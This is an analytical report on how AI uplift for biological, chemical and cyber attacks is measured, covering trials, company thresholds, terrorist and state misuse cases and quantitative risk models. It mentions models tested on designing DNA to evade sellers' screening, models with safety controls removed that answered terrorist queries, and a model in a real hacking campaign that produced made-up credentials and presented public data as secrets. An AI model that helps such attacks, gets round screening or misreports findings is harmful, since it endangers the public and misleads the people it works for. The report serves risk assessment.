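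Small differences between models' scores mean little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the virology test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59 to 55 percent and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56 to 59, which reversed their order. Some tests are also poor guides to what would work in a laboratory. In one, models must design DNA that would get past DNA sellers' checks and still function. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic plans to drop this test because the grading can fail designs that would work and pass designs that wouldn't.

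Anthropic also had specialists work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The ratings depend heavily on who was asked, because there were few raters and they disagreed so much.

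The reviewers found calculations wrong by a factor of ten and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its mistakes. This is somewhat reassuring about novices, who would carry the mistakes forward, but less so about trained scientists.

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of these weapons. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. In the card's summary, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 reaches the lower threshold. In the detailed section, it writes that this is difficult to say with full confidence, and that as a precaution it has treated earlier models as having reached the threshold.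 Caution is a good basis for choosing safeguards, but someone estimating the risk shouldn't treat a cautious assumption as a measurement.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the higher threshold because it produces few new ideas and has poor strategic judgment. In June, Anthropic had called the same decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

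The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results for Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Teams used the model to write research plans, some about viruses that infect bacteria and some about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model hasn't reached the higher threshold, but wants Anthropic to make clear what score would have changed its conclusion. He is right to ask, because if a company doesn't name that score in advance, outsiders can't tell whether it is applying a rule or making a fresh judgment each time.

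Outsiders also can't repeat some of the tests. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, notes in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that some headline results depend on internal test methods, large computing budgets or versions of the model that the public can't use. It adds that this is common across the industry, and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare and whether they had seen the test answers in training.

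Cybersecurity has fewer steps between capability and harm, because a model can carry out much of an attack itself and nobody needs a laboratory. OpenAI calls a model's cyber ability Critical if the model can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is the first model OpenAI has placed at this level. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 has the strongest cyber abilities of any model it had released by then. These results are much closer to a demonstrated attack than a virology score is, but they don't measure how many people would use the ability for harm or how quickly defenders would use the same models to fix the flaws.

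### Does AI help people do more?

In an early planning experiment that RAND published in 2024, researchers randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. They found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, meaning that if the chatbots had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 64 percent of the time. But 15 teams are too few to detect anything except a very large effect, and the chatbots dated from the summer of 2023.

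OpenAI ran a similar test with 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-4 gave them at most a mild advantage over the internet, and that this advantage was not statistically significant.

The best evidence about physical laboratory work comes from a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the trial, which involved 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants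 received only safety training and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely.

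With two more successes, the AI group would have done better than the group without AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculate that because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers therefore also pooled the results from all five tasks in the study, including two simpler ones. This analysis, which they had not planned in advance, suggests that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A larger share of people with AI also completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and those with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

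Amodei estimated that in mid-2025, roughly the same period, models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. The pooled result doesn't rule out a doubling, but it makes a tripling unlikely for a novice at a typical laboratory task. Amodei was citing Anthropic's own measurements of other tasks, so the two estimates don't directly conflict.

The trial doesn't show that gains multiply across obstacles. If they did, a gain of 1.42 times at each of four obstacles like those Aum faced would make overall success about four times as likely. The same pooled analysis suggests a ratio of only 1.32 for the three main tasks taken together.

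Experts had expected a much larger effect. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known. The median forecast was that 12 percent would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 percent, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work was when they started. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, forecast 8 and 16 percent. The groups were small, but the pattern is a reason for caution about specialists' estimates of what amateurs can do.

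AI made a much clearer difference in a computer-based trial by the company Scale AI and SecureBio, a nonprofit research organisation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some used only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025. The researchers report that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

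That figure is an odds ratio, which makes the gain sound slightly larger than it was. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent with AI, so they gave right answers about three and a half times as often, while the odds of a right answer rose roughly fourfold (from about 1:19 to 1:5). Novices with AI did better than experts without it on three of the four sets of questions that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than the novices using them.

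AI made no difference on one set of problems. For this set, the researchers had given both groups the scientific paper on which the task was based, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage. If they are right, much of AI's help to these novices was in finding and explaining the right source, which a determined person might do without AI, but more slowly. This is weak evidence, though, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this set.

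Nearly 90 percent of the people with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. This is worrying, but the finding applies to the safeguards of mid-2025, and some people who met a refusal may not have mentioned it.

**Why do the two trials differ?** The distinction Chan and colleagues draw between digital and physical work probably explains part of the difference, but it doesn't fit all the laboratory results. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which takes manual skill. It helped little with assembling DNA, the task with the most computer work, because the models often gave people the wrong sequences and materials. Newer models are much better at this kind of analysis, so the 2025 result may be most out of date for DNA assembly, where AI did worst.

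People's own opinions are a poor measure of uplift. Over the eight weeks in the laboratory, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while participants with AI became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Company reports often cite such opinions as evidence, and these results are a reason to give them less weight. For example, in the tests of Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 people in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have completed the task in the time available without the model, but nobody attempted it without the model.

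**Trials with experts.** Trained scientists may gain more from AI than novices do because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. In a trial from April 2026, Anthropic had biologists with doctorates write protocols, some using its models and others using only the internet. Those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, and the others averaged 0.37. Graders did not consider even the best protocols fully workable. Nobody has published a trial of whether AI helps experts in a physical laboratory, although they are the most likely to succeed there.

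The company Reflection tested whether its new model, Beam, would help a novice attacker more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. In the test, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten people planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, and the difference between the groups was not significant. This is a reasonable way to study marginal risk, because an attacker who can't get Beam can use Kimi K3 instead. But Reflection also concludes that neither model gives novices material help, which the test can't show because nobody in it worked without AI. Two models that helped an attacker equally would produce the same result. If every developer compares its model only with the last one released, the risk can also rise a little with each release without any one of them looking dangerous.

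The trials differ so much that their results can't simply be averaged:

| Trial | Models | Participants | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Summer 2023 | 15 teams | No significant difference in attack plans | Any effect that isn't very large |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 100 experts and students | Mild gain, not significant | Whether anyone could carry out the plans |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | 153 novices | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | A doubling of success |
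| Zhang and colleagues | Mid-2025 | 57 novices | Accuracy about 17% with AI, 5% without | All physical work |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Biologists with doctorates | Score of 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without | All physical work |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Late 2026 | 20 novices | No significant difference between two models | Whether either model helps at all |

### How well do trials represent attackers?

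Trials take much longer than the gaps between model releases. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The newest Anthropic model in the trial, Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in the last week of that work. By November 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as designed for "the most daunting technical challenges". The trial's finding of no clear effect is therefore evidence about models that are now well over a year old.

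Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior researchers, recommends in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that researchers run such trials about every six months. He thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can organise them, rather than the cost. He also wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. That makes sense, because by the time a trial finds a large effect, the public will probably have been using the model for months.

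Volunteers also differ from attackers, in ways that bias the results in both directions. Active Site's participants had a laboratory, all the materials and no reason to fear the police. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials in secret. But the participants could work only four hours a day and weren't allowed to study at home or ask anyone for help. A committed attacker could spend a year on the project, or recruit someone with training. Righetti writes that nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world.

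### Who has tried to use AI in attacks?

Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, for a study published in July 2026. They told her that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and that members of the Islamic State had come to train them to use it. None of this involved unconventional weapons. The interviews are important because much of the earlier evidence of terrorists using AI was about propaganda.

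Interviews can show that something happened but not how often. The people who leave a group and agree to talk may differ from those who stay, and they may misremember or exaggerate. None of the 27 mentioned unconventional weapons, but even if they were a random sample, as many as one member in ten could have worked on them. The interviews also don't show that AI made Boko Haram's attacks deadlier, since the group was killing people with bombs long before it had access to chatbots.

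Also in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a British organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, published *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, a test of what AI models will tell a would-be attacker. It reports that about a third of the responses from 27 leading models gave usable help. Models that anyone can download complied with almost every request once their safety controls were removed. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026), the test used almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist activity, each asked only once.

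A determined person would rephrase a question after a refusal, so the test probably understates what such a person could get from a model with safeguards. It may also overstate how much the answers matter, because graders judged their usefulness without anyone trying to use them. A usable response may be no better than what a search engine would provide. For 15 of the 27 models, however, the testers found information beyond what was publicly available, which is closer to real uplift. An average across models is also of little use to an attacker or a regulator. An attacker needs only the most helpful model, and a safeguard on one model does little if an unguarded one is nearly as good.

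The test shows how much help is available but doesn't measure how many people ask for it. Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a record of incidents, which is better evidence of actual attempts. It contained more than 30 cases by July 2026, according to WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) CTC Sentinel* (2026), a summary for water companies. The true number could be much higher, because an AI company can look for suspicious requests on its own service but can't see what people ask a downloaded model on their own computers.

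### What harm have people done with AI?

The best-documented cyber cases come from AI companies' own reports. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data and extort money from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. In November 2025 it reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

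The group broke into only a small number of its targets. The model sometimes produced made-up login details or presented public information as secrets it had found. These errors resemble those that reviewers found in biology, but they matter less in hacking. A hacker can test a password in a second and move on to the next target, whereas a laboratory mistake can waste weeks of work.

These cases show attempts and real harm, but they don't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without AI. A state's hackers could probably have attacked the 30 targets anyway, with more staff or more time. A criminal who lacked the skill to attack at all without AI would be stronger evidence of uplift, but a company can rarely establish that from an account's history.

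How successful an influence campaign looks depends on the measure used. In October 2026 the cybersecurity news site The Record described two campaigns in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of the claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The social media comments that the Iranian operators wrote with AI appeared to attract little attention.

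An official denial is evidence that a claim reached people, but not that they believed it. The number of articles measures how much the Iranians produced and placed, and is weak evidence of how many people read them. The operators also used older methods, such as the front organisation and the false identities, so AI was not the only cause of whatever reach they had.

Laboratory tests of this kind of misuse are less informative than recorded cases such as the Iranian comments, which real people mostly ignored. Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards run a simulated influence campaign, and the model scored within the range linked to one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because models now score so highly that the test barely distinguishes between them, and partly because the targets were simulated people.

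Company reports also give a selective picture, because they describe misuse that the company detected, and usually stopped, on its own service. An increase in reported cases could mean more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish. Victims of data theft or fraud often can't tell whether AI was involved, so they can't easily identify the cases that these reports leave out.

Still, cyberattacks and fraud are common enough for researchers to check estimates against what happens. Suppose a country records 1,000 serious cyberattacks a year, each independent of the others. Chance would rarely move the yearly total by more than about 60, so researchers could detect a rise of 200 within a year, though they would need other evidence to show that AI caused it. If models became much better at hacking but the total hardly changed, that would be a reason to doubt that test scores predict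 harm.

Mass-casualty attacks are too rare to check estimates of AI misuse risk against, as they were for most of the old terrorism forecasts. Even if AI tripled the rate from one attack a century to three, there would be a 74 percent chance of no attacks in the next ten years.

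## How are AI misuse risks turned into numbers?

Researchers divide an attack into steps, estimate each step and multiply the results. In the most detailed model of epidemics caused by lone attackers, the chance of one is about 0.15 percent a year, rising to about 1 percent if AI gives many science graduates the necessary skills. Both figures depend on a guess about how many people would try. Models of cybercrime are based on more data, but in the one case where human experts and AI models playing the role of experts both estimated the added risk, their estimates could differ more than tenfold. AI companies' safety policies mostly don't include such numbers.

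### A model of epidemics caused by lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research nonprofit GovAI, tries to work out what the result of an AI test would mean for the yearly risk of an epidemic. The model covers individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus in order to start one. It leaves out states, larger groups and agents such as anthrax, so it isn't an estimate of all biological misuse. The formula has six parameters:

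expected deaths a year = actors × laboratory success × operational success × radicalisation × escalation × deaths

| Parameter | Meaning | Evidence, as Righetti rates it |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | People with a given level of education and enough money to try | High |
| Laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory with no interference from the police | Low |
| Operational success | Share of those people who would also get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, including detection | Medium |
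| Radicalisation | Share who would spend at least a month on such a project in a given year | Low |
| Escalation | Chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people | Low |
| Deaths | Number killed if it does | High |

The "high" rating for deaths comes from records of natural pandemics. Nobody has ever started an epidemic of this kind on purpose, so the rating assumes that a deliberate one would be about as deadly.

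Righetti estimates the first four parameters separately for biologists with laboratory doctorates, for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and for everyone else with enough money. Righetti then compares a baseline with a scenario in which AI has passed two tests. In the first, a controlled trial, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who succeed in the laboratory within three months. In the second, AI helps them write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. The scenario assumes no new safeguards.

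In this table, arrows show the change from the baseline to the AI scenario. The fourth and last rows multiply Righetti's figures.

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People who could do it | 20,100 → 40,200 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
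| Number who would try, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks a year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

The last row amounts to one attack about every 120 years at the baseline and one about every 18 years with AI. Righetti assumes that a fifth of attacks would escalate into an epidemic, which makes the yearly chance of an epidemic 0.16 percent at the baseline and 1.1 percent with AI. These figures are close to Righetti's own results of 0.15 and 1.05 percent.

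The summary tables in Righetti's report label the operational row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the figures are the share who get through. The detailed section calls the same row a success rate and uses it that way in the calculation, where 65 percent of the 33,000 biologists who succeed in the laboratory also succeed operationally, leaving about 22,000. Righetti also gives three success rates for people without doctorates: 26 percent in the main tables, 33 percent in the summary and 50 percent in the text. At 50 percent, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 0.2 percent at the baseline and 2 percent with AI.

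### Medians and averages

Multiplying the 0.16 percent chance by Righetti's estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 4,000 expected deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000. Most of the difference comes from how the model handles uncertainty. Each input has a range as well as a central value. A computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this 100,000 times. Righetti reports the median, or middle, result.

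For a lopsided range, the median can be far below the average. If an epidemic is equally likely to kill 100,000, 1 million or 10 million people, the median is 1 million, but the average is 3.7 million because the worst case is so much larger. Righetti's range for deaths runs from 100,000 to 10 million, and the distribution assumed for it has an average of roughly 2.5 million and a median of about 1 million. Using the median in the multiplication gives 1,600 deaths, much closer to the simulated 2,000.

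The choice between median and average matters because expected loss is an average. If the simulated results have the same lopsided shape as the inputs, their average is about four times their median. Expected deaths would then be around 8,000 a year at the baseline and nearly 60,000 with AI, compared with the medians of 2,000 and 14,000 that Righetti reports. An official comparing the risk with the cost of a safeguard should use the average, though it is less reliable than the median because it depends heavily on the most extreme draws.

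### What drives the increase?

Righetti's AI scenario changes several inputs at once, and a laboratory trial could measure only one of them directly. Adding the changes one at a time, with the central values from the table, shows how much each contributes:

| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
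| Success also rises for biologists and for others | 0.69% |
| People without doctorates become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

Only about a third of the increase comes from the ten-point gain among science graduates. Righetti adds the rest by judgment, reasonably assuming that an AI able to teach graduates would also help other people, and that better odds of success would lead more people to try. Those extra attempts account for almost half of the increase, though nobody has measured how much better odds would raise the number of attempts.

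The ten-point gain is also hypothetical. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no gain for novices on a related set of tasks, although a ten-point gain was just within its margin of error.

Attackers' lack of patience could limit how much AI raises their success rate. Righetti estimates that of the attackers willing to spend a month on such a project, about a third would spend three months, 8 percent would spend a year and 4 percent would spend two years. An AI that helped only the most persistent would therefore barely raise the overall success rate. To raise it by ten percentage points, AI would have to help people who would otherwise give up within a few months.

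The scenario also changes which people account for most of the risk. At the baseline, biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of it, even though they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model. With AI, science graduates account for 60 percent and biologists with doctorates for about 20 percent. Security checks on professional laboratories would therefore cover most of the risk at the baseline but much less of it with AI.

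### How many people would try?

Radicalisation is the weakest input. Righetti's four sources of evidence gave answers that differ by several orders of magnitude. Recorded cases of people who might have pursued an epidemic weapon suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. Assuming such attempts are about as common as attempts to assassinate the US president gives 0.1 per million. Multiplying the number of people with extreme beliefs that might justify mass killing by the rate at which extremists act gives between 0.00002 and 0.01 per million, which Righetti treats as a minimum. Some surveyed experts gave rates as high as 100 per million, which Righetti thinks unreasonable and attributes to misreading the question.

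Righetti settled on a rate of 0.03 for science graduates, three times the rate from recorded cases, and 0.3 for biologists, who are more likely to think of such an attack and believe they could carry it out. Applied to all three groups, the rates imply that two or three people worldwide would spend at least a month on such a project each year, and nearly all of them would fail.

Records could easily miss people like that. The United States has had about eight public ricin cases this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year really intend to use the poison. If they are right, the public record misses at least 29 out of every 30 such people. Intelligence agencies may have better figures, but outsiders can't check them.

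The risk is proportional to this input, so if the true rates are ten times lower, every result falls tenfold:

| | Righetti's rates | Rates ten times lower |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance, baseline | 0.15% | 0.015% |
| Yearly chance, with AI | 1.05% | 0.1% |
| Deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 | 200 |
| Deaths a year, with AI | 14,000 | 1,400 |
| Value of the added deaths | About $100 billion | About $10 billion |

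For biologists and science graduates, cutting the rates tenfold only takes them to the bottom of Righetti's own ranges, but it would change the policy conclusion. Righetti argues that the AI scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. With the lower rates, AI would add about 1,200 deaths a year, and the case for calling that severe would be marginal.

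Even the ratio between the two scenarios is uncertain. If the biologists' rate alone were ten times lower, the baseline risk would fall by two-thirds, but the risk in the AI scenario would fall by only a fifth. AI would then multiply the risk by 17 instead of 7.

Escalation is nearly as hard to check. Righetti multiplies guesses of 40, 50 and 80 percent to get 16 percent, which the model rounds up to 20 percent. Much of the reasoning is unpublished because it could help an attacker, which is a good reason, but it means readers have to take this input largely on trust.

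### Do other forecasters agree?

Righetti paid six specialists and five superforecasters to review the model in early 2025. Each gave their own range for every input and then an overall estimate, which could differ from the model's result. The brackets show 90 percent ranges.

| | Yearly chance, baseline | Yearly chance, with AI | Deaths a year, baseline | Deaths a year, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
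| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers' medians | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's numbers and reasoning, which probably pulled their answers towards his. Some individuals also disagreed so much that their ranges for the same input did not overlap, which the medians don't show. The six specialists' median for the chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, while their median for deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. This can happen because a different person may supply the middle answer to each question, so the group's medians don't describe one coherent view.

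*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) is a larger survey of people who had not seen the model. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain levels of ability. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

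The median expert put the baseline at 0.3 percent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. In the flu case, it fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

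These results resemble Righetti's, but the two studies are not independent. Righetti helped run the survey and used its answers as evidence for several of the model's inputs. The survey's question also includes epidemics caused by groups, which the model leaves out, and sets the minimum death toll ten times higher.

Most of the experts surveyed thought that AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. If the experts' answers are taken literally, their median forecast for 2028 should now be 1.5 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

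That update may be too simple. An expert who sees AI pass the test five years early might conclude that the danger has arrived early, or that the test was a poor measure of danger. Two of the survey's answers support the second reading. The median expert thought that enabling half of all non-experts to make a flu virus would be slightly less dangerous than a high score on a written test, even though it would be an enormous and far more direct change. The experts may have taken the score as a sign of many other abilities, or they may have given a similar answer to anything that sounded alarming.

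Experts have also overestimated AI, as when forecasters of the 2025 laboratory trial expected it to help novices far more than it did. Because they have been too slow to predict AI's scores but have overestimated how much those scores would turn into practical help, we can't correct their risk estimates by simply raising them all. The institute does not appear to have repeated the survey.

The 2025 forecasts are more careful than most of those made after 9/11, in that they specify a year, a minimum death toll and what AI must have achieved. Even the higher estimate of 1.5 percent a year amounts to about 14 percent over a decade. That is lower than the median estimate of 20 percent for a major biological attack in Lugar's 2005 survey, which specified neither AI involvement nor a minimum death toll. The 2025 forecasts could still be inaccurate, despite being clearer and lower.

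### Nine models of cybercrime

Cyberattacks are common enough to provide real baselines. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each uses the same formula:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

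The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The team first used crime reports, police data and past cases to estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. It then chose hacking tests of increasing difficulty and asked experts how many attackers there would be, how often they would succeed, and how much damage they would do if they had an AI that could solve the tests up to a given level.

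Getting estimates from experts takes a lot of work. For one kind of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, each expert had to give about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, discuss them with the others and then answer again. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For the full set of nine risk models, the team instead used simulated experts, asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five people with different backgrounds. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

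Only the ransomware model has estimates from both human and simulated experts. On probabilities, such as the chance of completing a step, the simulated experts stayed within 6 percent of the human ones on average. On quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they do, their estimates were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps grow when the estimates are multiplied together. If one group's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half of the other's, its total is an eighth as large. In places, the human experts' estimate of the added risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

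Murray and colleagues accept that the other eight models, which rely on simulated experts alone, may therefore understate the risk. But nobody knows whether the human or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. The nine humans were not a random sample, and they also made odd errors. One gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

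Whether simulated experts give higher or lower estimates than human ones may also depend on which AI simulates them. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares simulated panels with human experts on similar questions and also finds close agreement on probabilities but not on numbers of attackers and attempts. However, when the attackers' AI was very capable, Claude Opus 4.1 predicted more added risk than the humans did, while GPT-5.1 stayed closer to the human estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, concludes that checking such estimates against real outcomes is still an unsolved problem, and that disagreement among human experts makes even their figures an uncertain standard.

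With the best AI of October 2025, estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine models and below it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the fall came from the method. Their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the lopsided ones in the baseline, and cutting off the long upper end of a range lowers its average even if the typical value stays the same.

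Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for showing where people disagree. Here, specialists broadly agree on how AI changes an attacker's chance of success, but not on how many more attackers there would be. That number is also the main gap in the biological model.

### Attempts, success rates and harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar calculation to look for a standard that would apply to all AI companies. They multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, with and without AI, and take the difference. They then adjust the result for who can use the model. Attackers have the most access to a model that anyone can download, less to a public service, and the least to a service limited to vetted customers.

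One calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It then estimates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six out of ten tries. About 73 percent of the added cost would come from low-skilled crime such as phishing and ordinary malware.

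The authors say that almost every other input is their own assumption. They chose the baseline figures for each kind of attack so that the total would be $500 billion. They also ignore how AI helps defenders, which it probably does most against the low-skilled crime that makes up most of the total. If defenders' AI cancelled all the growth in that crime, $18.25 billion a year would remain.

The result is still far above the reference point of $1 billion, which comes from a California law on catastrophic AI risks. But the law refers to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a year's total from mostly small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the $1 billion only as a rough guide. The comparison can still mislead, because enough petty fraud would exceed $1 billion without any catastrophe.

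To stay below $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what a public service gives them. Nobody has shown that customer checks work that well. The 1.5 percent figure may be the paper's most practical result, because an auditor could test how often impostors pass the checks but couldn't test a guess about the number of future criminals.

The threshold Anterola and colleagues finally propose does not depend on the dollar figures. Stronger safeguards would apply once a model completed the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. To keep one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they require the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero. With the method they name, though, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so the requirement does not prevent this. A rule requiring, say, three successes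 in 20 tries would serve their purpose better.

For biological weapons, they conclude that there is too little evidence to support any numerical threshold, and they give no figures for attempts or deaths. Righetti had published such figures a year earlier. The two positions are compatible because a rough estimate can show which inputs matter most and still be too uncertain to serve as a limit that companies must obey.

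### Thresholds without numbers

Companies define their existing thresholds in words rather than numbers. For known biological weapons, Anthropic's threshold in April 2026 was a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. OpenAI's was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's was uplift that causes "additional expected harm at severe scale". None of these definitions specifies how much uplift is enough to meet the threshold. If a trial found that AI raised novices' success from 5 to 8 percent, each company could decide for itself whether that result met its threshold.

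The baseline a model is compared with matters as much as the adjective used to describe its help. A new model may help a novice much more than the tools of 2021 did, but hardly more than other current models. OpenAI's wording specifies the baseline, while Anthropic's leaves it open.

The vagueness has caused trouble for the companies too. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that many models already give "significant help" with novel weapons if its higher threshold is read literally, but that this reading doesn't match the risks it has in mind. A company can't easily show outsiders that it is following its own threshold if it has to set aside the threshold's literal meaning.

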